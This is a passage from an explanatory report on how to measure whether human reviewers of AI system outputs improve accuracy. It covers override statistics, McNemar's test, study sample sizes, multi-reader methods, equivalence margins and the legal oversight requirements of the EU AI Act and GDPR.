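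Another advantage of a good referral rule is that reviewers see a higher share of wrong answers. About 55% of the answers that the default set-up sent for review were wrong, compared with 30% of all its answers. Reviewers therefore have fewer correct answers that they could change by mistake, and if the prevalence effect carries over, they should also be more willing to override wrong ones.

Researchers can also change the ceiling by choosing which cases to study. When *Beyond accuracy* kept only the 908 questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers changed. The excluded questions contained nearly half of its errors. Leaving out disputed cases makes it easier to agree on reference answers, but it also removes many of the errors that a reviewer might have corrected.

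### Checking a study against live records

Records of overrides in live use, like those for the bail judges and the Ontario risk tool, can show whether a study's rates carry over. An organization that keeps such records can compare them with what its own study predicts. For yes-or-no decisions,

override rate = e·r + (1 − e)·f

In the earlier example, reviewers in the study corrected 80% of errors and spoiled 5% of correct outputs. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers who behave the same way at work would override it in about 8.8% of cases. If the live log shows overrides in only about 4%, we can tell without any reference answers that reviewers at work are behaving differently.

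The log alone doesn't show whether the difference is good or bad. The more reluctant reviewers in that example, who correct 60% of errors and spoil 1.3% of correct outputs, would override 4.2% of cases and raise accuracy by 1.8 points. Reviewers who accepted half of the outputs unread, but otherwise behaved as they did in the study, would override 4.4% of cases and lower accuracy by about 0.4 points. Reference answers for the overridden cases would distinguish the two groups, because about 71% of the reluctant reviewers' overrides would be right, compared with 46% of the inattentive reviewers'.

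## Sample size, variation between reviewers and the meaning of no difference

Suppose a log from live use contains 40 overrides and 24 of them are right, for a net gain of eight correct decisions. If every override were as likely to be wrong as right, luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 13% of the time. Before an organization concludes that its reviewers improve accuracy, or that they add nothing, it needs to know how large a difference luck could produce in a study of that size.

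### Testing the difference with overrides alone

Only corrective and harmful overrides can show whether review helps or harms, because in every other case the system's output and the final decision are either both right or both wrong.

If review made no difference on average, corrective and harmful overrides would be equally common. Researchers can therefore treat each one as a coin toss and ask whether the split is too uneven to be luck. This is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947:

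z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of corrective overrides and c is the number of harmful ones. Overrides that replace one wrong answer with another count towards neither. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, which means that if review made no difference, chance would produce such an uneven split less than 5% of the time. In the earlier example with 35 corrective and 20 harmful overrides in 1,000 cases, z is 15 / √55, or 2.02, which is just significant.

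Researchers sometimes compare the two accuracies as if they came from separate groups of cases, which discards most of this information. If the system in the example is right 95% of the time, the reviewed system is right 96.5% of the time. A test for separate groups then gives a z of 1.66. If the system is right 80% of the time, the same overrides give a z of 0.85. McNemar's test gives 2.02 in both cases, because the overrides are the same.

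Calculating z also requires the numbers of answers spoiled and corrected, not just the two accuracies. In the earlier example, GPT-4's score on 200 arithmetic problems fell from 191 to 183 when it reconsidered its answers. If it spoiled eight right answers and corrected nothing, z is −2.83 and the loss is clearly significant. If it spoiled 17 and corrected all nine of its errors, z is −1.57 and the loss could easily be due to chance.

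Different versions of the test can give different results. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in about 5% of such studies. The formula above did so 4.3% of the time on average and never more than 5.4%. The "exact" version, which textbooks traditionally recommend for small samples, did so only 2.0% of the time on average, so it is too strict and misses real differences. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called the mid-p test. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it detected real differences almost as well as the formula.

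With 35 corrective and 20 harmful overrides, the p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance) is 0.043 from the formula, 0.044 from the mid-p test and 0.058 from the exact test. A researcher who chose among these methods after seeing the data could report either a significant gain or no significant difference.

### How many cases a study needs

The number of cases depends on how often reviewers override and how evenly the overrides split. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual entry for a statistics program, gives a formula. Let s be the share of cases with a corrective or harmful override, and let d be the corrective share minus the harmful share, which is the added value of review. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level, the number of cases is very close to

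n = (1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the study's power.

Suppose reviewers make corrective overrides on 3.5% of cases and harmful ones on 2.5%. Then s is 0.06 and d is 0.01. The two terms in the brackets are 0.480 and 0.206, which add up to 0.686. Dividing that sum by 0.01 and squaring the result gives about 4,700 cases. A study of 1,000 cases would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting this gain.

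| Corrective overrides | Harmful overrides | Added value | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.5% | +1 point | 1,570 |
| 3.5% | 2.5% | +1 point | 4,700 |
| 6.5% | 5.5% | +1 point | 9,400 |
| 3.25% | 2.75% | +0.5 points | 18,800 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. In the first three rows, the same gain is much easier to detect when reviewers rarely override the AI, because overrides that cancel each other out add noise but no gain.

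Planning a study this way requires guessing both shares. For yes-or-no decisions, s is the override rate, which an organization can take from its log without reference answers. It can then set d to the smallest gain that would matter to it.

Only about 280 of the 4,700 cases would need reference answers, because reviewers would override the AI only in those cases. A trial that randomly assigned live cases to review or no review would need about 13,500 cases to detect an improvement in accuracy from 95% to 96%, and all of them would need reference answers.

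### Many decisions by few reviewers

These calculations treat every override as independent evidence. In practice, a few people make all the overrides, and one person's overrides have a lot in common. For example, a reviewer who misunderstands a guideline will make the same harmful override repeatedly.

Suppose reviewers add 1 percentage point to accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between reviewers, and five reviewers split the 4,700 cases. The random selection of cases gives the measured gain a standard error, or typical error, of about 0.36 points. The random selection of reviewers adds a standard error of 2 / √5, or about 0.89 points. The combined standard error is about 0.96 points, nearly as large as the gain.

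Ten times as many cases would reduce the combined figure only to about 0.90, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only five reviewers. Dividing the original 4,700 cases among 50 reviewers would reduce it to about 0.46. An 80% chance of detecting the gain would require roughly 60 reviewers and 10,000 cases. Most studies are far smaller. The Roe and Metz model is widely used to simulate such studies, and *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* lists four to ten as the usual number of readers in radiology.

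A similar problem arises when several people review the same cases. If five reviewers each judge the same 100 outputs, the study has 500 decisions but only 100 outputs that could contain a subtle error, and if one reviewer misses an error, the others are likely to miss it too.

Radiologists have dealt with both problems for decades, using what they call multi-reader, multi-case methods. The best known is the Obuchowski–Rockette method, which Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe in detail. It starts from each reader's accuracy under each condition, such as with and without AI, and breaks it into parts:

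accuracy = overall average + effect of the condition + effect of the reader + extra effect of the condition on that reader + error

The extra effect accounts for the possibility that a condition helps some readers more than others. The method also allows errors to be correlated between readers, because they saw the same cases. It then estimates how much the result would vary with new readers and new cases, so the conclusion can apply beyond the people and scans in the study.

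Researchers can measure the added value of review by subtracting the system's accuracy from each reviewer's accuracy on the same cases and analysing those differences. The system's outputs are the same for everyone, so any variation between reviewers comes from how they used those outputs.

Hillis and Schartz used data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. From these data, they calculated how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC.

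| What the study's conclusions apply to | Patients needed with five readers |
|---|---|
| Similar readers and similar patients | 213 |
| Similar patients, but only these five readers | 126 |
| Similar readers, but only these patients | 166 |

The first figure falls to 134 patients with eight readers, but even 2,000 patients would not be enough with three. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, to draw conclusions about readers in general.

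A study doesn't always aim to generalize beyond the reviewers it tested. If a small hospital wants to know whether its three radiologists improve its software's accuracy, it can reasonably leave out the variation between them. A supplier who cites the hospital's result to sell the software elsewhere needs to account for that variation, because the radiologists there will be different. A study should say whether its claim covers only the reviewers it tested or reviewers in general.

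The AUC suits scores, but many reviews end in a yes or a no. For those, the Obuchowski–Rockette method also works with sensitivity or specificity. Another option is a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much results vary between readers and between cases. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used the Obuchowski–Rockette method for AUC and mixed models for accuracy, and found a modest improvement in AUC but no significant change in accuracy.

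### Reviewers who help and reviewers who harm

Reviewers can differ widely, even within one profession. Carragher and Hancock (2022) cite a test in which passport officers were, on average, no better than untrained people at telling whether two photographs showed the same person. Individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. A border agency that tested only a few officers could greatly overestimate or underestimate their average accuracy.

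Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) studied how people's face recognition ability relates to facial-recognition software in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), they gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test of face recognition and compared human judgements of how similar faces look with the results of six commercial and open-source systems. People who scored higher on the test agreed more with the algorithms. Agreement sometimes also depended on whether the faces were Black or white, in ways that differed between systems. Dobolyi advises measuring how good a person is at the task, as one would with an AI model.

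This is good evidence that who does the reviewing matters, but the study measured agreement about how similar faces are, not how often reviewers overrode the algorithm. Strong face recognizers would probably reject fewer correct matches. It is less clear that they would also catch more false ones, because someone who sees faces much as the algorithm does might be fooled by the same pairs of strangers. An agency would need to measure how often its reviewers reject correct matches and how often they catch false ones, using its own software.

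When a study has only a few participants, one of them can account for most of the average improvement. In Lee and colleagues' study of children's X-rays, three radiologists raised their specificity by an average of 15.9 percentage points with the AI's help. One radiologist, who started very low, at 55%, improved by 37.6 points, and the other two improved by about five points each.

The average effect of review can also be zero even though every reviewer changes accuracy. Suppose ten reviewers each check 1,000 outputs from a system that is right 95% of the time, and each overrides 30 of them. Five reviewers make 20 corrective overrides and 10 harmful ones, and the other five make 10 corrective and 20 harmful. The totals are 150 corrective and 150 harmful, so z is zero and review seems to make no difference. But the first five reviewers each raise accuracy on their outputs by 1 percentage point,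 and the other five lower it by the same amount. Counting overrides wouldn't reveal this difference between reviewers, because everyone made 30.

Testing the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal it either, because each has a z of 1.83 or −1.83, which isn't significant. But we can test all ten together by squaring each reviewer's z and adding up the squares. If no reviewer had any effect, the total would average about 10 and exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time. Here it is 33.3, so the reviewers almost certainly differ by more than luck would explain.

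The organization could then give all the work to the five better reviewers, but it should check its choice on later cases, as Angelova and colleagues did with the judges. When each reviewer makes only a few overrides, some can look skilled by luck. If ten reviewers with no effect on accuracy make six overrides each, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them will get five or six right.

Opposite effects can also cancel out across types of case. On Shi and colleagues' safety questions, seeing the AI's candidate answers hardly changed people's overall accuracy, although their accuracy fell sharply where the AI was wrong and rose where it was right.

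### "Not significant" and "negligible"

A nonsignificant result may mean that the difference is tiny or that the study was too small to detect it. In the MRI data, the two kinds of scan differed by 0.044 in AUC, which wasn't significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.088. Hillis and Schartz point out that if a difference of 0.08 would matter to doctors, this study can't show whether the true difference matters or is negligible.

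To show that a difference is negligible, researchers need to say beforehand what they would count as negligible. This equivalence margin is the largest difference in accuracy that they agree to ignore. They then test whether the data rule out anything larger, in either direction. For the usual 5% level, this comes down to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because it leaves out 5% at each end, one for each direction.) For the added value of review, the interval is approximately

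(b − c) / n ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

where n is the number of cases.

Suppose a hospital decides to ignore differences in accuracy of up to 1.5 percentage points. In one study, reviewers make 4 corrective and 4 harmful overrides in 200 cases. The 90% interval for the effect of review runs from −2.3 to +2.3 points, so the effect could still exceed 1.5 points. In another study, reviewers make 20 of each in 1,000 cases. The interval runs from −1.0 to +1.0 points, so the hospital can call the effect on accuracy negligible. McNemar's test gives a z of zero in both studies, so it doesn't distinguish them.

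Showing that a difference is negligible can take as many cases as detecting one. If reviewers' overrides correct or introduce an error in 4% of cases, and their true added value is zero, a study needs about 1,500 cases for an 80% chance of showing that accuracy with and without reviewers is equivalent to within 1.5 percentage points. For a margin of 1 point, it needs about 3,400.

Researchers have to base the margin for a negligible difference on the consequences of errors. At a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year, a 1.5-point difference in accuracy means 1,500 more wrong decisions, which many people would not ignore. Researchers also have to fix the margin before they see the results, because any difference looks negligible if the margin is wide enough.

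A very accurate system needs an especially narrow margin. If a system is right 99% of the time, flawless reviewers could raise its accuracy by only 1 percentage point, so with a margin of 1.5 points even they would count as making no difference. It makes more sense to set the margin as a share of the system's errors, such as a tenth, though this will require a large study.

A hospital considering removing its reviewers needs to know that accuracy would not fall much, but it doesn't need to rule out an improvement. It can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the added value of review is below the margin. Hillis and Schartz show that such a study needs fewer patients if the new arrangement is truly a little better. In their example, a study with a true advantage of 0.02 in AUC and a margin of 0.03 needs the same number of patients as an ordinary test to detect a difference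 of 0.05.

### Five ways to find no difference

Studies can fail to find a significant difference for different reasons. Each row below describes an invented study of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The intervals assume independent cases and would be wider if a few reviewers made all the decisions.

| Reason | System errors | Corrective overrides | Harmful overrides | Added value in points (90% interval) | Next test |
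|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers never override | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 (−0.3 to +0.3) | Same cases without the system's output |
| Gains and losses cancel | 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 (−1.0 to +1.0) | Results by reviewer, type of case and severity |
| Nothing to correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (−0.3 to +0.3) | Seeded errors or harder cases |
| Too few cases | 150 | 70 | 60 | +1.0 (−0.9 to +2.9) | More cases and more reviewers |
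| Noisy reference answers | Uncertain | 27 | 17 | +1.0 (−0.1 to +2.1) | A second, independent set of reference answers |

If reviewers override nothing during the study, McNemar's formula divides zero by zero and is undefined. The formula for the interval also fails, because it gives a width of zero, as if the study had proved that reviewers will never override anything. A better limit is the highest override rate that could plausibly produce no overrides in the sample. If reviewers override a share x of cases, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 is (1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when x is 0.3%. The table therefore gives ±0.3 points.

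The catch rate is much less certain, because it depends on the 50 errors and not on all 1,000 cases. If reviewers catch a share r of errors, the chance that they miss all 50 is (1 − r)⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

If reviewers catch none of 50 errors, their catch rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of errors. If there were only five errors and reviewers caught none, the exact limit would be 45%, and the study would provide very little evidence about whether reviewers can catch mistakes. The limit assumes that the errors are independent. If all 50 come from one misread abbreviation, the reviewers have missed only one kind of error, and they might do better on others.

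The next step is to find out whether these reviewers could have caught the 50 errors. Researchers can mix those cases with ordinary ones and give them to similar reviewers without the system's output. If those reviewers get most of them right, the output probably discouraged the original reviewers from using what they knew. If they get most of them wrong, the cases are too hard for them, and asking reviewers to pay more attention is unlikely to help. Researchers can also check whether the software makes it difficult to change an answer.

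When reviewers make 20 corrective and 20 harmful overrides, the added value is again zero, although the log looks different. These reviewers catch 40% of the system's errors and spoil 2.1% of its correct outputs. Their effect on accuracy is negligible with a margin of 1.5 points, but they change 40 people's results, and some of those changes may matter far more than others.

Researchers should therefore break the 40 overrides down by reviewer, type of case and seriousness of the error. For example, blurred scans might account for 15 of the corrective overrides and only two of the harmful ones. The hospital could then send only blurred scans for review, which on these figures would raise accuracy by 1.3 points. But anyone who searches enough types of case will find one like this by chance, so the hospital should test the new rule on fresh cases.

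A log with no overrides can mean that the system made no errors or that the reviewers never override. Telling these apart requires reference answers for the unchanged cases, so checking only the overrides is not enough. In this sample, the system made no errors, so reviewers had nothing to correct and their catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Finding no errors in 1,000 cases does show that the system's error rate is probably below 0.3%, so even perfect reviewers could add at most about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on similar cases.

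At an error rate of 0.3%, a study would need nearly 17,000 cases to collect 50 natural errors, which could take a very long time. Researchers could measure the catch rate much sooner by seeding errors, but this would have the drawbacks that the airport studies revealed. They could also test the system on harder cases, such as scans from an older machine, though the result would then apply only to cases of that kind.

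In the study with 70 corrective and 60 harmful overrides, z is 0.88, so the difference is far from significant. But the interval extends well above the 1.5-point margin, so the study doesn't show that review makes no difference either. It shows almost nothing about the size of the difference, except that a large loss is unlikely. A thousand cases were enough to show equivalence when reviewers made 40 overrides, but not when they made 130, because each extra override adds noise.

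If review really adds 1 point here, a new study would need about 10,200 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers should also spread those cases over more reviewers. They should set the new total in advance, because checking the data repeatedly and stopping once the result is significant makes it more likely that the result is due to chance.

Random errors in the reference answers shrink measured gains and losses alike, so they can hide a real effect. In the last row, suppose reviewers actually made 30 corrective and 14 harmful overrides, which would give a significant z of 2.41. If a random 20% of the reference answers are wrong, the measured counts will be about 27 and 17, and z will fall to 1.51. These counts look just like those from a study with slightly too few cases. Disagreement among the experts who set the reference answers is the sign of this problem. If two panels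 each independently get a random 20% of answers wrong, they will disagree on 32% of cases.

*Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* shows how unstable results can become when experts disagree and positive cases are rare. Seven reviewers examined recordings of brain activity for signs of a prolonged seizure, and their majority view served as the reference answer. By that standard only eight cases were positive, and individual reviewers' sensitivity ranged from 12.5% to 100%. Leaving out one reviewer cut the number of positive cases from eight to three, and leaving out another lowered the AI's sensitivity from 87.5% to 75%, although the AI's outputs were the same.

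Before collecting more cases, researchers who suspect mistakes in the reference answers should get new answers for the overrides, ideally from a definitive test or from experts who haven't seen the earlier ones. More cases can make up for random mistakes, but if 20% of the reference answers are wrong, a study needs about 2.8 times as many cases to detect the same true gain. If the mistakes favour the system or the reviewer, more cases only make the wrong result look more certain.

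## Whether a finding of no gain shows that oversight is decorative

Suppose a study finds that the people who check an AI system's outputs don't make its decisions any more accurate. Critics may conclude that the oversight is decorative, meaning that it has practically no influence on the final decisions. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Review exists to correct the system's errors.
2. A sound study found that review didn't improve accuracy.
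3. Review that doesn't improve accuracy doesn't influence decisions.
4. The study covered the conditions for which review exists.

If all four premises are true, the oversight is decorative. Researchers can establish the lack of improvement with a study large enough to rule out any difference that matters. The other premises are harder to defend, and the claim that review has no influence if it doesn't improve accuracy is false.

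### Decorative, ineffective and harmful review

Decorative review leaves the system's outputs unchanged. Ineffective review changes decisions without making them more accurate overall, so readers can't distinguish it from decorative review if a study reports only accuracy. Harmful review makes decisions less accurate.

| Type of review | Corrective overrides per 1,000 cases | Harmful overrides per 1,000 cases | Change in accuracy |
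|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative | 0 | 0 | None |
| Ineffective | 20 | 20 | None |
| Harmful | 10 | 40 | −3 points |

The difference between decorative and ineffective review matters when an organization wants to improve its review process. If the only aim is fewer errors, reviewers whose corrections and mistakes cancel out are currently worth no more than reviewers who never change anything. But the reviewers in the ineffective example did correct 20 errors, so preventing half of their harmful overrides would raise accuracy by one percentage point. Reviewers who never override make no corrections, so the organization can't improve accuracy in the same way.

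A log with no overrides doesn't prove that review is decorative either, since the system may have made no errors. Oversight is decorative only if reviewers would have accepted other outputs too, and testing that requires an experiment.

### Changing the output but not the case

Experiments that show reviewers the same case with different outputs can also measure influence. Researchers could take 100 applications for a benefit and randomly decide, for each reviewer, whether the system appears to recommend approval or refusal. For each application, they would then calculate

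pull of the output = share approved after "approve" − share approved after "refuse"

The review is decorative if the pull is 1 for every application, because the decision then follows the output regardless of the case. If the pull is 0, the output has no effect and the reviewers are in practice deciding alone.

Most real results would probably fall in between, and an average across all cases could mislead. A reviewer who can't tell whether a borderline application qualifies has good reason to follow an accurate system, so a strong pull on such cases isn't a failing. Clear-cut cases are more informative. Suppose an application plainly breaks the rules, and 95% of reviewers approve it when the system recommends approval but only 3% do when it recommends refusal. The pull is 0.92, so the reviewers check very little.

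In the mammogram experiment, the deliberately wrong suggestions badly misled the inexperienced radiologists, but their review wasn't decorative, because they still corrected some of those suggestions.

How often people agree with a system is much weaker evidence, because they may have reached the same answer without it, as the Dane County judge usually did.

Reviewers can also think for themselves but have no influence because nothing happens when they object. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective oversight requires "causal power", the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. It contrasts this with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's actions by default. An organization can look for these by tracing a sample of overrides to the resulting letter,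 payment or treatment. If reviewers entered 40 overrides and the system's original answer went out all 40 times, the review was decorative, however good their judgment.

### Testing whether reviewers know something the system doesn't

Influence is only useful if reviewers know something that the system doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a way to test this. Let X be the information available to an algorithm, Ŷ a person's decision and Y the outcome. If the person adds no information, then

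Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

To test whether a person uses information the algorithm lacks, researchers find pairs of cases with the same or nearly the same algorithm inputs, X, and swap the person's two decisions in a random selection of pairs. If the person was only reacting to X or guessing, their decisions are unrelated to the outcomes among cases with the same X, so swaps will improve the fit with the outcomes about as often as they worsen it. If swaps nearly always worsen the fit, the person must have been able to distinguish cases that the algorithm could not.

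Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score, based on nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse, could have been used instead. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within 30 days.

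The doctors seem to have used information missing from the score, even though they were less accurate than a rule based on it. They were right 55% of the time, while admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time. The researchers matched 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. In 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the doctors had correctly admitted the patient with the bad outcome, which would almost never happen by chance. They may have learned, for example, that a patient was taking blood thinners, which increase the risk of severe bleeding but aren't part of the score.

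The doctors' caution explains some of the gap in accuracy. They admitted 86% of all patients, including 99% of those who had a bad outcome. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 0 would have admitted the same share of patients who had a bad outcome, but discharged only 19% of those who did not, compared with the doctors' 24%.

The same test works for review if X is the system's output. Suppose a system outputs "no disease" for 1,000 patients, and a reviewer changes 40 of these outputs to "disease". Of those 40 patients, 8 (20%) are ill, compared with 29 (3%) of the other 960. The reviewer knows something useful, because the patients they picked are over six times as likely to be ill. Yet the changes lower accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, because 32 of the 40 are wrong. If the hospital gave those 40 patients a definitive test instead of a diagnosis, it would find the 8 who are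 ill without misdiagnosing the other 32.

A knowledgeable reviewer can also fail the test. Someone who accepts every output adds no information to the decisions, even if they privately disagree with some of the outputs. Researchers can find out what such a reviewer knows by asking for a judgment before showing the output.

The test is harder to interpret when a decision changes the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to college advisers at Georgia State University, who received an algorithm's alerts about at-risk students. The advisers logged what they did in 5,269 meetings, choosing from a list of 20 actions such as sending a student to career counselling. Five of the actions were related to students' later grades or to whether they stayed enrolled, even among students with similar records. The advisers' notes also showed that they responded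 to money problems and other personal circumstances missing from the algorithm's data.

This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the advisers chose well. Suppose tutoring helps every student equally and advisers assign it at random. Tutored students will still do better than others with the same records, so the advisers will pass the test without any skill in choosing. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't establish this kind of expertise. The trial that produced the data randomly assigned students to this advising programme or to ordinary advising, and the programme improved grades and graduation rates. But the trial had no group that received the algorithm's suggestions without an adviser, so it can't show what the advisers added.

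### What the law requires of reviewers

Correcting errors is only part of the purpose of legally required review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces its text. Under Article 14, oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The people responsible for it must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system.

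Article 14 doesn't require a measured gain in accuracy. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) calls it a capability standard, meaning that someone must be able to override the system, and argues that regulators have little means of verifying this ability. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

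Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organization could try to avoid this rule by having someone approve every output without reading it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes European guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The British regulator warned that a decision still counts as solely automated if a person has "rubberstamped" it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put this idea into law, treating a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement.

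These rules concern people's involvement, ability and authority, and none of them sets a minimum improvement in accuracy. Proof that reviewers have no influence is therefore probably more damaging legally than proof that they bring no gain. For example, a caseworker who studies each file and changes 40 decisions, half of them for the worse, may bring no net gain in accuracy, but the review is hardly a token gesture because it affects the outcomes.

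Critics have a good reply under the AI Act. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and its stated aim is to reduce risk. If reviewers missed all 50 dangerous errors in a realistic test, it would be hard to call their oversight effective. But a finding of no average gain is weaker evidence, because reviewers could prevent a few injuries while making a similar number of harmless mistakes.

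Langer and colleagues expect compliance tests to range from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether reviewers have training, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. Reviewers could have all three and still never catch an error. An experiment would measure whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly, but it would cost far more, and organizations might have to repeat it whenever the system or staff changed. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. The experiments described earlier could supply much of the missing evidence, though regulators would still have to decide what result is good enough.

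A minimum override rate would be a poor standard. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that decisions are solely automated. Suppose a system is right on 99% of yes-or-no cases, and its reviewers override 5% of outputs to show that they are involved. Those overrides would correct errors in at most 1% of cases and introduce errors in at least 4%, so accuracy would fall to 96% or lower.

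### Green's criticism of oversight requirements

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion and 7 required "meaningful" human input. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring them to do it anyway makes flawed algorithms seem safe.

For the first flaw, Green cites research in which people followed wrong advice and overrode good advice, and explanations and training failed to solve the problem. London police officers reviewing facial recognition matches judged them correct at three times the true rate. Green also notes the irony that agencies often adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge the predictions.

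Green's example of the second flaw is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, since a score that never changes a sentence can't improve sentencing, and by that reasoning the algorithm was decorative rather than the judge.

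Sterz and colleagues read the evidence more hopefully. They call the results mixed, cite studies in which people caught automated systems' errors, and say researchers are identifying the conditions that help. They also describe critics, Green in particular, as asking for evidence of complementarity, which is a higher bar than improving on a system already in use. This only partly answers Green, who also argues that people's overrides usually make things worse, which would leave accuracy below that of the system alone.

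Later studies don't settle the dispute. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' data fit Green's description. But the Dane County judge made fewer errors on violent crime than the tool would have made alone, and the law students in Los Angeles may have slightly improved their assistant's accuracy. Green's generalization seems too strong to cover every kind of review, but it's a sensible starting assumption when people check a system that outperforms them.

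Another reply is that even mediocre reviewers can improve an error-prone system, and Green himself says that government algorithms often have high error rates. Green answers that an agency should repair or abandon an algorithm that it doesn't trust without frequent overrides. This is persuasive when the agency has a workable alternative, but review may still be worth having during the months that a repair takes.

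A case from Detroit shows why even a large gain from review may not justify using a system. Police there wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief later put the system's error rate at 96%. If a reviewer rejected half of the system's matches at random, accuracy would rise from 4% to 50%, because nearly every rejection would be right. But of every 100 matches, the reviewer would still accept 48 that were false.

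Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than simply removing the reviewers. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its proposed form of review works, and get approval through a public process. The evidence would come from laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring in use. None of the policies he surveyed required such experiments before adoption.

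The main practical objection is the cost that Langer and colleagues describe. Small towns may not be able to afford a series of experiments for every tool they buy, but many could afford to keep a paired log and have someone independent check the overrides. This would show whether reviewers improve accuracy in ordinary use, but not whether they protect people in other ways.

### Rare failures and gradual decline

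A study can correctly report no gain and still contain none of the cases that justify review. If a severe failure occurs once in 100,000 cases, a study of 5,000 cases has only about a 5% chance of including one.

Review might be worthwhile for that one case. Suppose review adds 200 minor errors per 100,000 decisions, each causing 1 unit of harm, and the severe failure would cause 1,000 units. Review then reduces total harm if reviewers have a more than 20% chance of catching the severe failure.

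Critics can fairly object that this argument could justify any form of review, since someone can always imagine a disaster it might prevent. Defenders of review should specify in advance which failure reviewers are meant to catch, then seed errors of that kind to test whether they do. The test should also include unusual outputs that are correct, because an unnecessary intervention can be as dangerous as a missed error.

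The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows that danger. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that cooling water was escaping through a jammed valve, and the control room had no direct reading of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted. A journalist later claimed that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps on.

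Another defence of review is that people will notice if a system gets worse. In Schlicker and colleagues' study of heart sounds, few participants noticed even a drastic decline. An organization could test its own reviewers by gradually worsening a copy of the system, away from live decisions, and recording how long they take to report a problem.

A study of whether reviewers notice when the system gets worse should compare them with a simple audit. Suppose the system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. If experts check 200 random outputs a month and raise the alarm at 16 or more errors, they have about an 86% chance of noticing in the first month, and they would raise a false alarm in fewer than 5% of normal months. If reviewers take longer than the audit to notice a decline, detecting decline isn't a good reason to have them check every case. They might still notice a strange new error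 that affects too few cases to show up in an audit.

### Appeals, blame and accountability

Appeals differ from routine review because the person affected can provide new facts. A welfare applicant may explain that a payment the system treated as income was a loan. A study in which reviewers see only the original file can't show how well appeals work.

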